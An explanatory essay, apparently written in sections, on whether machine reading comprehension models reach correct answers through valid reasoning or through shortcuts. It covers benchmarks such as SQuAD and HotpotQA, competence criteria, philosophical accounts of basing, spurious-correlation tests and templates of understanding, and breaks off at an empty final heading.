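# Whether reading comprehension models answer for the right reasons, and how to define the reasoning they should show

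## Why a correct answer does not show how it was reached

Machine reading comprehension is a task in natural language processing, the part of computer science that deals with human language. A program receives a passage and a question, and must answer the question from the passage. Researchers use the task to measure how well machines process language. Some of the earliest test questions came from primary-school exercises. Models now match or beat the human score on several standard tests.

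Those scores count right answers but do not show how a model reached them. This matters when the model is used on new texts. A method that depends on some regularity in the test questions will fail where that regularity is missing, and the failure cannot be predicted from the score.

### The task and its scores

Answers come in three forms. In extractive tests, the model copies a stretch of words, called a span, from the passage. In multiple-choice tests, it picks from a list of options. General language models can also write an answer in their own words.

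The best-known extractive test is the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, or SQuAD. Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) paid crowdworkers to write questions about paragraphs from 536 Wikipedia articles and highlight the answers, which produced 107,785 question-answer pairs. For example, one paragraph mentions that precipitation "falls under gravity". The question is "What causes precipitation to fall?" and the answer is "gravity".

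Two later benchmarks require more of a model. DROP has questions that require counting, adding or sorting numbers found in the passage. HotpotQA has multi-hop questions, which are meant to require combining two or more facts. *State-Centric Decision Process* (2026) describes the usual HotpotQA setup, in which the model gets ten paragraphs, two with the needed facts and eight distractors. Often a "bridge" entity, such as a person or a company, links the two facts.

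Two metrics dominate. Exact match gives a point only if the model's answer is identical to an annotator's, ignoring punctuation and the words "a", "an" and "the". F1 gives partial credit for shared words. It combines precision (the share of the model's words that appear in the annotator's answer) with recall (the share of the annotator's words that appear in the model's):

- The annotator's answer is "monsoon trough"; the model's is "movement of the monsoon trough".
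- Precision is 2/4 and recall 2/2, so F1 = 2 × 0.5 × 1 / (0.5 + 1) = 0.67, while exact match is 0.

If a question has several accepted answers, a response is scored against the one it matches best, and the benchmark score is the average over all questions. Two people in Rajpurkar and colleagues' data gave the two answers in the example to the same question. The researchers measured human scores of 77.0 for exact match and 86.8 for F1, and disagreements of this kind explain most of the gap between those scores and 100.

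Two kinds of model matter here, fine-tuned encoders and general language models. An encoder is a neural network that turns each word of a text into a list of numbers reflecting its context. Google's BERT (2018) is the standard example. Developers first train an encoder on large amounts of ordinary text, then fine-tune it, which means training it further on a benchmark's own questions and answers. For an extractive test, the fine-tuned model scores every word in the passage as a possible start and as a possible end of the answer, and outputs only the chosen span. General language models generate text word by word and can usually answer without any training on the particular benchmark. They can also draw on stored knowledge, meaning facts learned in training that they can use without the passage, and many write out their reasoning before they answer.

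### One answer, several routes

*Machine Reading, Fast and Slow* (Ray Choudhury, Rogers and Augenstein, 2022) illustrates the difficulty with a SQuAD question about where the author of *Thoughts on Machiavelli* was born. The passage begins, "Leo Strauss was a political philosopher and classicist. He was born in Germany". It also mentions the United States and names Strauss as the book's author. The correct answer is Germany.

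A careful reader looks for the author of the book and finds Leo Strauss. The reader then looks for a statement about a birth, finds one that refers to "He", and works out that "He" is Strauss. That last step is coreference resolution, recognising that two expressions refer to the same person or thing.

A model could also answer "Germany" just by noticing that the question calls for a place and that, of the two places in the passage, "Germany" is closer to the word "born". This method does not use the book, its author or the pronoun, so it would give the same answer if the question asked where the author of *Moby-Dick* was born.

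On the original passage the two routes cannot be told apart, since both end at the same word. They part on a slightly different one:

> Leo Strauss was a political philosopher and classicist. He was born into a merchant's family in Germany. His student Allan Bloom was born in the United States. Strauss wrote *Thoughts on Machiavelli*.

Here the place name closest to "born" is the United States, so a model that picks the closest place name answers incorrectly. The second route is a shortcut, which is a way of reaching correct answers on a benchmark without the intended reasoning that fails when the cue it relies on is absent.

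One changed passage does not settle the matter, though, because there are more than two ways to arrive at "Germany".

| Route to the answer | Original passage | Changed passage |
|---|---|---|
| Find the author, then work out who "He" is | Germany | Germany |
| Take the place name nearest to "born" | Germany | United States |
| Take the first place name in the passage | Germany | Germany |
| Recall Strauss's birthplace from training | Germany | Germany |

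A model that answers "Germany" both times probably did not choose its answer by distance. It may still have picked the first place name or ignored the passage altogether. Mentioning Bloom's birthplace before Strauss's would expose a model that picks the first place name, and replacing Germany with Norway would expose one that ignores the passage. Each other explanation needs its own test, and evaluators can only test for explanations that somebody has thought of.

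The classic case of such a mistake is Clever Hans, a German horse that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping a hoof. In 1907 the psychologist Oskar Pfungst showed that the horse was reading its questioner's involuntary movements. It got 50 of 56 answers right when it could see the questioner and 2 of 35 when it could not.

A hidden test set usually does not catch shortcuts, even though the model has never seen its questions. Rajpurkar and colleagues divided their articles at random into training, development and test sets, and workers recruited in the same way, under the same instructions, wrote the questions for all three. Any habits those workers had therefore appear in every set, so a cue that helps a model in training also helps it on the test.

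### How the available wrong reasons changed

Matching words between the question and the passage could help a model considerably on SQuAD. Rajpurkar and colleagues labelled 192 of its questions by hand and found that only 13.6 per cent required combining information from several sentences, a category that includes resolving pronouns. Their simple statistical model identified the sentence containing the answer 79.3 per cent of the time. It was much worse at finding the exact words of the answer, and its F1 of 51.0 was far below the human score.

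Neural networks closed that gap quickly. According to *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021), the best F1 on SQuAD rose from 67.75 in August 2016 to above the human score of 91.22 in September 2018. A month later, an ensemble of BERT models reached 93.2 on Stanford's SQuAD leaderboard. SQuAD 2.0, a harder version, added more than 50,000 questions that the passage does not answer, and models passed the human score on it in ten months.

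Rajpurkar and colleagues computed the human score by comparing one worker's answer with the answers of others, so it measured how closely people agreed on which words to highlight. A fine-tuned model sees tens of thousands of examples of where workers start and end an answer, and it can use them to gain points over an individual worker without understanding the passage any better.

Ray Choudhury and colleagues list work going back to 2016 that found models relying on shallow patterns, including experiments in which an added, distracting sentence led models to wrong answers. They also tested a crude rule that takes the sentence sharing the most words with the question, then picks a name of the type the question seems to ask for. On SQuAD, this rule earned an F1 of 26.7 out of 100. On a benchmark built around coreference, it earned 21.5, against 50.9 for the smallest BERT model they tried.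 So even a weak model must do more than apply this rule, but the scores don't show what else it does.

The fine-tuned encoders had mostly learned the quirks of one dataset. A large language model may never have trained on that dataset, but it may well have learned the answer elsewhere. *CRiT-QA* (Yun, Kwon and Kim, 2026) gives the example "Who founded the company that distributed the film *UHF*?" A careful reader would find the distributor in one text and its founder in another. A language model correctly answered "Mike Medavoy" without being given any passage.

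Models still use the older kind of shortcut. Yun and colleagues also report a question asking which county contains Mark Dismore's birthplace. The model had a paragraph describing the city of Greenfield as the seat of Hancock County, Indiana, and it correctly answered "Hancock County". When asked where Dismore was born, however, it answered that the question was unanswerable. It had apparently picked a county because the question asked for one, without identifying his birthplace.

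Having a model write out its reasoning does not fully solve this problem, because the steps can themselves supply a cue. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) tested this with constructed tasks in which a planted signal agreed with the right answer throughout training. In one case, the signal was an intermediate value that the model could copy from its own written steps. In another, it was whether the final answer appeared at an even or odd position in those steps. When the signal no longer agreed with the right answer at test time, models trained to write out their steps often followed the signal.

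The classic benchmarks are now of little use for ranking the best models. The top entries on Stanford's SQuAD leaderboards date from 2021, with 95.7 F1 on the original version and 93.2 on SQuAD 2.0. For DROP, the score aggregator Wizwand lists 92.2 F1 for the language model DeepSeek-R1 and 96.4 for people. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) examines 60 benchmarks, including SQuAD 2.0 and DROP, and compares the gap between the best and fifth-best models with the uncertainty in their scores. The leading models score so closely on 29 of the 60 that the paper rates saturation as high or very high. Among benchmarks more than five years old, the share is 54.5 per cent. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI, 2026) reports that evaluations designed to stay hard for years now saturate in months.

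Models seem further from solving HotpotQA. Yun and colleagues measured 66.3 exact match and 81.5 F1 for Gemini-2.5-Pro, and 64.2 and 80.4 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, both models from 2025. F1 is higher because many answers that fail exact match still share words with the expected answer, so some of the lost points come from differences in phrasing. Scores also depend on how the model is prompted. In *Track, Rank, Crack*, Liu (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6 search the supplied paragraphs with different prompting schemes, and exact match ranged from about 57 to 66.

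Akhtar and colleagues treat saturation as neither good nor bad in itself. If a benchmark is valid, scores bunched near the top may mean that models have mastered the task. Whether a reading benchmark is valid depends on how the models get their answers, and a higher score cannot show that.

### Two problems

Judging a reading model therefore involves two separate problems: defining the right reasoning and finding out whether the model uses it. Ray Choudhury and colleagues set out both at the start of their paper. They suggest asking whether a model produces its answers by valid ways of finding and combining information, instead of whether it "understands" language. They define competence as giving correct answers, relying on relevant information, and being consistent on unfamiliar material.

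Evaluators need to define the reasoning a model should show before they test it, because they can't interpret the results without a standard. Suppose a researcher finds that the word "born" influenced a model's answer to the Strauss question more than any other word. This doesn't show whether the model reasoned correctly, since a careful reader and a shortcut would both use "born". The finding becomes informative only if someone has already specified that "He" and "Leo Strauss" should matter as well. The expected reasoning is a statement, made before testing, of the content and steps that count as a valid way to reach the answer. If the evaluator writes it afterwards, almost any result can be made to look reasonable.

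Even a large and varied set of tests depends on some theory of reading. A shortcut that never failed on any text would be hard to fault, but no test set covers every text, so somebody has to choose the variations. Adding Allan Bloom to the passage, for example, is a fair test only because his birthplace should not affect the answer. Anyone who builds such a test already has a view about which parts of the text should count, and it is better to write that view down so that others can dispute it.

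The right reasoning is not always obvious, either. For the question about rain, Rajpurkar and colleagues described two steps, finding the phrase "falls under gravity" and then recognising that "under" indicates a cause here, not a location. Few readers would notice themselves taking the second step. People also skim, as Ray Choudhury and colleagues point out, and superficial cues mislead even capable students, so how people read is an uncertain guide to how a model should. If the Strauss passage mentions only one man, "he" can only refer to him, and an evaluator has to decide whether a model that never considers an alternative has skipped a step or didn't need one.

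## Deciding what counts as a right reason

Ray Choudhury and colleagues state their standard as three conditions, which they mean to apply to any language task, including translation and text classification. A system has human-level competence at a task if and only if it meets all three:

- Correctness: it performs the task correctly, which in a reading test means finding the right answer.
- Relevance: its answers depend mainly on information that a competent human would consider relevant too.
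- Consistency: it keeps doing so under distribution shifts that would not trouble a competent human speaker. A distribution shift is a difference between a model's training examples and the examples in a test.

The conditions allow occasional mistakes, since people make them too. They describe how a model behaves over many questions, so a model can't meet them with a single answer.

Lucky guesses are the easiest case to deal with. A model that guesses among four options gets about a quarter of its answers right, so it will fail a long enough test on correctness alone.

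Memorised answers are harder to judge, because recall is sometimes the right method. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) quotes an exam question that asks for the name of the fallacy of treating a lack of evidence as proof. Even a person could not work out the answer, "appeal to ignorance", without having met the term. In a reading test, however, the answer should come from the passage, even if what the model recalls is true. A model that merely remembers where Leo Strauss was born therefore does not meet the relevance condition.

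Memorisation also comes in degrees. Nwadike and colleagues give the example of two models facing a school mathematics problem that is new to both. A model that has seen only three problems of that style may have to reason its way through, while one that has seen 10,000 may just complete a familiar pattern.

A model can also find the right information and then apply a crude rule to it. Suppose a passage gives the lengths of two rivers and the question is which one is longer. A model that always picks the larger number uses the same figures as a careful reader. It ignores the word "longer", but it still relies mostly on relevant information, so it could pass the relevance condition. It would answer wrongly if asked which river is shorter. Ray Choudhury and colleagues raise this kind of problem against a proposal to judge machine readers by whether they extract a template of facts, such as the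 places, times and causes in a story. They conclude that a definition must cover the process as well as the information, yet their own relevance condition mentions only information, so in practice the consistency condition has to catch crude rules.

The last case is a valid pattern that no human knew. In a footnote, Ray Choudhury and colleagues imagine a system that predicts patients' health from previously unknown drug interactions. Experts would accept these as new knowledge, but would reject predictions based on the release dates of Marvel films, however well the dates happened to fit. A pattern counts as a right reason if a competent person would find it relevant after learning of it.

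That is sensible, but it conflicts with the rule that evaluators should write down the expected reasoning before they test. Evaluators can guard against reasons invented afterwards by requiring evidence from outside the model, such as a clinical trial that confirms the interaction. The problem should be rarer in reading tests, because most of the evidence for an answer is in the passage.

### Judging by answers alone

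Older definitions are based only on what a machine does and have no relevance condition. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) thought it absurd to settle whether machines can think by surveying how people use the word "think". He replaced the question with a test in which a human judge holds a conversation with the machine.

Burges (2013), in *Towards the Machine Comprehension of Text*, applied the same approach to reading but disliked Turing's version of it. He objected that the test had led researchers to work on fooling people, and that it penalised a machine for being too good, even though a user might be delighted to realise that no human could be so clever. By his definition, a machine comprehends a passage if it can answer any question about it that most native speakers could answer correctly. Those speakers must agree that the machine's response answers the question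 and contains nothing irrelevant.

This definition has two advantages. It can be applied without a theory of reading or access to the model's internals, and its "any question" requirement is demanding. A model that picks the place name nearest to "born" may get Strauss's birthplace right, but that rule won't help it with other questions native speakers could answer, such as who wrote the book or whether Strauss was born in the United States.

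In practice, nobody can ask every question. Burges and his co-workers released a test of 660 short stories for readers of about seven, with four questions per story. Random guessing gets 25 per cent of the questions right. A simple word-matching method gets about 60 per cent, but that doesn't mean it comprehends 60 per cent of the stories.

Burges also describes a question-answering system called AskMSR, which combined web search with hand-written patterns. When asked how many feet are in a "lightyear", it replied "Winnie the Pooh", apparently because of Buzz Lightyear, another Disney character. A programmer could prevent this reply by requiring a number as the answer to any "how many" question, but the system would be no better at working out what the question meant. Burges saw no reason to think that such repairs would fully solve the problem. He wanted systems whose errors people could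 trace to a cause, which a purely behavioural definition does not require.

The relevance condition helps to fill this gap, because knowing what a model's answers depend on gives evaluators some reason to expect it to do well on texts they have not tested it on.

### Having a reason and answering because of it

Philosophers who study knowledge have worked on a similar problem in people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Basing Relation* defines the basing relation as the relation between a belief and a reason for which someone holds it. Moore (2023), in *Can the Epistemic Basing Relation be a Brain Process?*, distinguishes having reasons for believing from believing for reasons.

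A model that receives the Strauss passage has a good reason to answer "Germany", however it uses the text. It is right for the right reason only if it answers "Germany" because of what the passage says about Strauss. The philosophical theories are about people's mental states, but an evaluator can use the structure of these theories without deciding whether a model has beliefs.

Most of these theories require the reason to cause the belief, but not every causal link is enough. In an example by the philosopher Alvin Plantinga, someone suddenly sees Sylvia, gets rattled, drops a cup of tea and scalds their leg. Seeing Sylvia helps cause the belief that the leg hurts, but it is not evidence for that belief.

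Suppose an evaluator running a reading test deletes the sentence that names Strauss as the book's author, and the model's answer changes. The sentence affected the answer, but deleting it also shortened the passage. A model that favours names in a certain position might have changed its answer for that reason alone.

One response, by the philosopher Kevin McCain, defines causes through interventions. Roughly, one thing causes another if changing the first would change the second in a regular way. On his account, a belief rests on a set of reasons if each of them directly causes it and if together they would still sustain it were every other direct cause removed. This suggests testing a model by changing the supposed reason to see whether the answer changes, then disabling the other direct causes to see whether the answer stays the same.

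McCain's insistence on direct causes is awkward for multi-hop questions, though. On this view, if someone infers B from A, and then C from B, the belief in C does not rest on A. Likewise, an answer about who founded a film's distributor would rest on the distributor's name but not on the text that supplied the name. McCain replies that the belief in C still depends on the belief in A, even if it does not rest on it. An evaluator of multi-hop reading needs this looser notion of dependence because the question is meant to test the earlier step too.

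The philosopher Keith Lehrer gives a stranger example. A lawyer's client is accused of eight murders, and everyone believes he committed all of them. The lawyer, who has complete faith in fortune-telling cards, concludes from them that the client is innocent of the eighth. He then finds a complicated argument from the evidence that shows this, and he sees that the argument is sound. But he so strongly wants the murderer of all eight victims to have been found that only the cards can convince him.

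Lehrer thought the case showed that the lawyer could know his client was innocent through an argument that did not cause his belief. The philosopher Alvin Goldman disagreed, saying that a belief held solely because of the cards is not justified. Marshall Swain proposed a compromise in which a belief can also rest on a reason that would have caused it if the actual cause had been absent.

A language model that recalls Strauss's birthplace, but could also have found it in the passage, is in much the same position as the lawyer. An evaluator might replace Strauss with an invented person and find that the model then answers from the passage. On Swain's account, the model's original answer would count as resting on the passage too. On a plain causal account, the test shows only that the model can use the passage, not that it did so for Strauss. The evaluator has to keep Strauss's name and change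 his birthplace in the passage to find out which source the model uses when both are available. Someone who plans to use the model on documents that correct or contradict common knowledge needs the result of this second test.

*Epistemic basing relation* (Bondy, 2017) describes another approach, on which people hold a belief for a reason if they would tend to revise or give up the belief on losing the reason. An evaluator can easily test a model this way by removing the reason from the passage. But a model may have two sufficient reasons at once. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this to a table with a leg at each corner and a fifth in the centre. Removing the central leg changes nothing, although it could hold the table up without the others. So if a model gives the same answer after the reason is removed, that does not prove it ignored the passage.

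Bondy also mentions accounts that identify people's reasons for a belief by what they would say if asked to defend it. Applied to a model, this would mean accepting its explanation of an answer as its real reason for giving it. The lawyer's case shows the risk, since he could recite an excellent argument that had not convinced him.

### Whether the standard has to be human

The relevance and consistency conditions both refer to a competent human. This makes sense in a reading test because people write the passages for other people, and human annotators decide which answers are correct. In *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) give a more general argument, which they then qualify, that humans are the only undisputed example of thinking with language and that language models learn from human-written text.

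They worry that evaluators will treat any difference from human thinking as a defect, which they call mechanistic chauvinism. A model's competence depends on how widely its method works, not on how closely the method resembles ours. In their example, a model that has learned a general method of addition is competent even if no person adds numbers that way. A model that stores a huge table of sums and their answers is not, because it cannot handle a sum that is missing from the table.

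Millière and Rathkopf accept that research has to begin with human abilities, but they want researchers to use those abilities as a guide to what to look for, not as a requirement. They also warn against writing human biology into the definition of an ability. If comprehension required neurons by definition, computers would be ruled out without any experiment.

The relevance condition restricts what information a model relies on but allows any method of processing it, so this objection to requiring human-like processing does not apply. A network could work out that "He" means Strauss by a calculation no person would recognise and still meet the condition, as long as its answer depends on the right words in the right relation and continues to do so in new passages.

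The consistency condition is more open to challenge, because a change that is trivial for people may not be trivial for a model. Millière and Rathkopf discuss an experiment in which Lakretz and colleagues found that people did better than language models at matching subjects and verbs across nested clauses. The people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received none. When Lampinen later put a few examples in the models' prompts, the models did as well as people or better, even on more deeply nested sentences. Before concluding that a model lacks an ability, an evaluator should check that the test did not introduce some unrelated obstacle. Having to answer at once can be such an obstacle, since some models fail under that condition but succeed when they can write out intermediate steps.

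Sugawara, Stenetorp and Aizawa (2020), in *Benchmarking Machine Reading Comprehension*, reach a similar position by way of test design. They draw on psychology to describe what a reader should be able to do, and on construct validity, which is whether a test measures what its designers intended. But they say explicitly that they are not arguing for models that mimic human comprehension. Human reading defines the behaviour a model should show, and how the model produces that behaviour is a separate matter.

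People often read badly, which is another reason to separate the target from the means. Someone who reads "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods" is more likely to say afterwards that the man hunted the deer than someone who reads a version in which he hunts a pheasant. The deer sentence never states what he was hunting. According to the psycholinguistic theory of "good-enough" processing, such errors occur because readers leave some ambiguities unresolved, fall back on rules of thumb and analyse a sentence fully only when the task requires it. The evidence for these claims is mixed, but the misreadings themselves are a problem for using ordinary human behaviour as the standard. A competent reader's considered judgement about what is relevant is a better standard.

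In *A Dual-Task Paradigm to Investigate Sentence Comprehension Strategies in Language Models*, Emura and Sugawara (2026) tested whether language models make comparable errors while also doing another task. They used implausible sentences such as "The cocktail blended the bartender", which readers may misread by swapping the roles, along with plausible versions. The models read the sentences in three settings: alone, with arithmetic scattered among the words to ignore, and with the same arithmetic to solve. They then answered a yes-or-no question about who did what.

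When GPT-4o, o3-mini and o4-mini had to solve the arithmetic, their accuracy tended to fall more on implausible sentences than on plausible ones, although o3-mini and o4-mini stayed close to 100 per cent. These models made many of their mistakes on sentences such as "The chef sent the friend to the gift", which seems sensible if the reader skips the small words. GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3, Llama-3.3 and Gemma-3 generally did worse when the arithmetic was present, but having to solve it made no clear difference, so its presence alone may have misled them.

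The researchers also recruited 33 people and kept 14 after screening. The gap in accuracy between plausible and implausible sentences was 6.4 percentage points when participants had to do the arithmetic and 2.5 points when they saw only the sentence. This agrees with earlier research on people, but the group was too small for a statistical test. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so their error rates are weak evidence about current models.

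The experiment still matters for setting a standard. Emura and Sugawara describe the shift towards plausible readings as human-like and, in a technical sense, rational, but it is a mistake in a test of whether a model answers from the passage. The results for GPT-4o also suggest that a model can follow the grammar in one setting and rely more on plausibility in another, so a conclusion about its reasoning applies only to conditions like those tested.

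### When a cue is a shortcut and when it is knowledge

Anyone who applies the relevance condition has to separate relevant cues from irrelevant ones. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) draw this line very strictly in *Competency Problems*. They define a competency problem as one in which no single feature of the input, such as the presence of a word, carries any information about the answer. If there are two possible answers, each must be equally likely whatever word the input contains. They argue that language understanding is a competency problem, so every correlation between a single word and the answer is spurious.

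Their main example is the word "amazing" in film reviews. Most reviews that contain it are favourable, but a competent reader would not judge a review by that word alone, knowing that it can follow "not" or be sarcastic. In their view, a model that learns this correlation has learned how reviewers tend to write, not how words combine to express an opinion.

Such correlations appear easily when people write or select test questions. Gardner and colleagues describe this with a simple model. Suppose questions containing a certain word are at first evenly split between the answers "yes" and "no". Whenever the word appears with "no", the writer discards the question with probability r and drafts another. On average, 1 − r "no" questions with the word remain for every "yes" question with it, so the share of "yes" among questions with the word is 1/(2 − r). This share is 0.5 when r is 0, and 0.6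 when the writer discards a third of the "no" questions.

To find such words in a real dataset, they use a standard test of proportions:

z = (p − p0) / √(p0(1 − p0)/n)

Here n is the number of times the word occurs, p is the share of those occurrences with a given answer, and p0 is the share one would expect if the word carried no information. Suppose a word occurs in 400 two-option questions, and 240 of them have the same answer:

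- The observed share is p = 240/400 = 0.6, and the expected share is p0 = 0.5.
- The denominator is √(0.5 × 0.5/400) = 0.025.
- So z = (0.6 − 0.5)/0.025 = 4.

If the word carried no information, a z of 4 or more would occur about three times in 100,000. Such a value is strong evidence that the word carries information if the word was chosen in advance, but weaker evidence if it was found by searching a whole vocabulary. Gardner and colleagues tested 28,000 words in SNLI, a dataset in which a model must decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. With three possible answers, p0 is 1/3. They set the overall significance level at 0.01 and divided it by the number of words, which raises the required z to about 5. The word in the example would not meet that threshold, but a very large number of words in SNLI did.

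The result also depends on the amount of data. At a threshold of 5, a word that occurs 400 times must appear with one of two answers at least 62.5 per cent of the time to be detected. For a word that occurs 40,000 times, 51.3 per cent is enough. Collecting more questions in the same way makes small biases easier to detect, and easier for a model to learn, without reducing them. Using a more varied group of question writers may help, but only if they do not share the same habits.

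The expected share, p0, should match that answer's share of all answers in the dataset. If 60 per cent of them are "yes", p0 should be 0.6, and a word with 240 "yes" answers out of 400 is exactly average, so z is zero. The test suits questions with a fixed set of options better than extractive ones, where the answer can be any stretch of the passage.

A correlation in the data does not prove that a model uses it, so Gardner and colleagues tested a fine-tuned model on single words from SNLI, with no sentence around them. For each of the three answers, they compared the 50 words with the highest z against the 50 with the lowest. The model gave each answer between 7.9 and 14.7 percentage points more probability for its high-z words than for its low-z words. The researchers acknowledge that these inputs were very unnatural. The model may treat the same words differently inside a sentence.

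Their strict rule has exceptions even in their own data. They also examined whether a phrase belongs with a verb or a noun, as in "ate spaghetti with forks" and "ate spaghetti with meatballs". Almost all the examples with the verb "have" followed by "of" had the same answer. They do not regard this correlation as an artefact, and a model that learns it has learned some grammar, because in modern English an "of" phrase almost never attaches to "have".

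Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, develops this objection using the sentence "the pizza was amazing". Suppose the reviewers like pizza, so that "pizza" as well as "amazing" goes with favourable reviews. Other reviewers might dislike pizza, but they are unlikely to use "amazing" as a criticism. Replacing "pizza" with "movie" also leaves the review favourable, while replacing "amazing" with "greasy" does not. Eisenstein calls the answer counterfactually invariant to a word if changing only that word never changes the answer. The correlation with "pizza" is suspect because the answer is invariant to "pizza", though it does depend on "amazing".

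He also shows that correlations appear even when the data are collected without bias. A dataset might have equal numbers of favourable and unfavourable sentences, with nine in ten written directly ("was delicious", "was disappointing") and the tenth negating the opposite ("wasn't disappointing", "wasn't delicious"). Of the sentences containing words of praise, 90 per cent would then be favourable. The adjectives and negations would both be uninformative only if people wrote "wasn't disappointing" as often as "was delicious". Even in that balanced dataset, changing either word could still reverse the meaning. A word can therefore legitimately matter to the answer whether it passes or fails the z test.

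Eisenstein concludes that identifying harmful correlations requires knowledge of the subject and the language. The z test is still useful for finding candidates, which someone must then judge. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) adds that in language tasks the answer often does depend on the suspicious feature. Negation, for example, strongly predicts "contradiction" in SNLI, and adding "not" to a sentence often does create a contradiction. A model should not ignore such a word, but it should also not rely on the word without determining what it applies to.

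Sugawara and colleagues point out that the line between bias and knowledge also depends on how widely a pattern holds:

| Where the pattern holds | What it counts as | Example |
|---|---|---|
| In one dataset | Dataset-specific bias | The answer is usually in the first sentence |
| In large collections of text | Word-association bias | "Amazing" usually appears in favourable reviews |
| In everyday experience | Common sense, which can fail in unusual situations | People who are asleep do not notice someone leaving |
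| In the real world, without exception | Factual knowledge | Leo Strauss was born in Germany |

Even factual knowledge can be a shortcut when the purpose is to test reading. Sugawara and colleagues suggest using fictional or counterfactual passages, so that a model cannot answer from what it already knows. To test common sense in unusual situations, the designer should remove questions that a model can answer with ordinary common sense.

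The same reasoning applies to a model in use. Suppose a hospital's discharge letters always give the admission date first. A model that finds the admission date by reporting the first date in each letter will always be right, and its rule reflects how that hospital lays out its letters. The rule becomes a shortcut when the hospital changes its template or starts receiving letters from elsewhere. Evaluators have to know which letters the model will read before deciding whether the rule is acceptable.

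## Specifying what a reader should understand from a text

To apply the relevance condition to a text, an evaluator has to decide what a competent reader would learn from it. One approach is to list that content without specifying how the reader works it out. For the Strauss passage, the list would include where Strauss was born, what he wrote and who "He" refers to.

Designers of reading tests have seldom written such lists. Dunietz, Burnham and colleagues (2020) argue in *To Test Machine Comprehension, Start by Defining Comprehension* that designers have mostly looked for questions that are hard for models, without first deciding what a model should understand. They compare this to training as a sprinter by copying whichever gym exercises look hard.

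### Difficult questions and useful ones

Designers made benchmarks such as DROP and HotpotQA harder than earlier ones because models could answer many of the earlier questions by matching words. Dunietz and colleagues object that harder questions are not necessarily more useful, because someone who needs a fact from a document does not care how many inferences it takes to find it.

Question writers also leave out anything that seems obvious to them. Examiners do the same because they can assume that their students know it, but a model may lack that knowledge, and an application may depend on it. Dunietz and colleagues invent a landowner's account of a hunter who followed a deer onto private land, stepped on a crumbling wall and broke his wrist. The hunter says he didn't see the boundary sign, and he is threatening to sue. Few people writing a reading test would ask where the hunter was when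 he fell or whether he has already sued, but a program advising the landowner on whether to hire a lawyer would need both answers.

The researchers propose choosing a class of texts, working out what content matters in it, and writing general questions that fit any text of that class. They call this set of questions a template of understanding. They wrote one for short stories, because accounts of events also appear in legal claims, medical notes and customer complaints. It has four groups of questions:

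- Spatial: where are people and things over the course of the story, and where do events happen?
- Temporal: what happens, in what order, and how long does each state of affairs last?
- Causal: how do events and conditions bring about other events mechanically?
- Motivational: how do characters' beliefs, desires and emotions lead them to act?

Ideally, a model could answer these questions about everything the story mentions or implies. An annotator's written answers for one story form a "record of understanding".

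### Why Rover ran inside

In Dunietz and colleagues' example, it is raining. When Allie arrives, a dog called Rover runs out of the door, barks when he feels the rain and runs straight back in.

In the spatial part of the record, Rover is in the yard until he runs back, and in the house from then on. In the temporal part, Allie arrives just before Rover runs out, and it is still raining at the end. The story never states that it is still raining, but readers assume it.

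Motives are harder to write down. "Why did Rover run inside?" has many acceptable answers, from "it was raining" to "dogs dislike getting wet". To fix what a full answer contains, Dunietz and colleagues treat every "why" question as a comparison with something else that could have happened. Here the question becomes why Rover ran inside, rather than staying put. The answer is a chain that follows both possibilities in parallel:

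| Link in the chain | If Rover runs inside | If he stays put | What supports the link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | He will be in the house | He will be in the yard | He is outside now, and running to a place gets you there |
| Rain | He will stay dry | Rain will fall on him | It is raining, and rain falls on things outdoors but not on things indoors |
| Preference | He gets what he prefers | He gets what he likes less | Most dogs would rather stay out of the rain |

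The answer depends on the comparison, so if the question were why Rover ran inside rather than walked, the chain would have to explain his hurry. Causal questions work the same way, except that each link ends in an event or condition instead of a preference. For example, a plant looks brown rather than green because it is unhealthy, and it is unhealthy because it gets little light.

### Asking the same thing twice

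Dunietz and colleagues tried the template on two stories from RACE, a multiple-choice benchmark that draws on English-learning materials for Chinese school students. In one story, a driver called Mr Green asks an old man the way to the Sun Hotel. The old man gets into the car and directs him about twelve miles to a small house, which turns out to be the old man's own. He then tells Mr Green to go back nine miles to the hotel.

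One annotator wrote a rough record for each story and a question for every statement in the record. The annotator and several colleagues then added wrong options meant to be tempting, for instance by reusing words that appear near the question's words in the passage. This produced 201 questions with an average of 5.1 options. Of these questions, 71 per cent were about causes and motives, and the rest were about space and time.

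The questions formed 98 groups, each with two or occasionally more versions of a question that asked for the same information in different ways. Under group scoring, a model gets credit only if it answers every version correctly.

The researchers gave the questions to XLNet, a model of BERT's generation. After fine-tuning, it answered 81.75 per cent of RACE's own questions correctly. It did far worse on the new ones:

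| | XLNet | Two human readers (average) | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single questions | 37% | 96% | 15% |
| Whole groups | 20% | 93% | 4% |

The two rows together indicate how often a correct answer survived rewording. Nearly all the groups were pairs, so dividing the group score by the single-question score gives a fair estimate:

- For XLNet, 0.20/0.37 = 0.54. When it got one version right, it got the other right about 54 per cent of the time.
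- For the human readers, 0.93/0.96 = 0.97.

If success on one version had been unrelated to success on the other, XLNet's figure would have been about 37 per cent. Some of what it used therefore carried over between wordings, but nearly half of its correct answers depended on luck or on something specific to one version.

Group scoring does not identify that something, and it does not detect a shortcut that works for both wordings. A failed group can also mislead if one version requires more than the other. In one pair, the first question asks what happened when the two men drove together, and the answer, "They came to a small house", is almost word for word in the story. The second asks how the old man's directions turned out. To answer that they led where he wanted to go, a reader must also realise that he had wanted to go home.

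The experiment is now mainly of historical interest. Dunietz and colleagues tested only XLNet, on two stories, but expected other leading models to do no better because they were all similar to it. It is also hard to tell how much of the drop from 81.75 per cent came from the content of the questions and how much from the deliberately misleading options.

### Three levels of understanding

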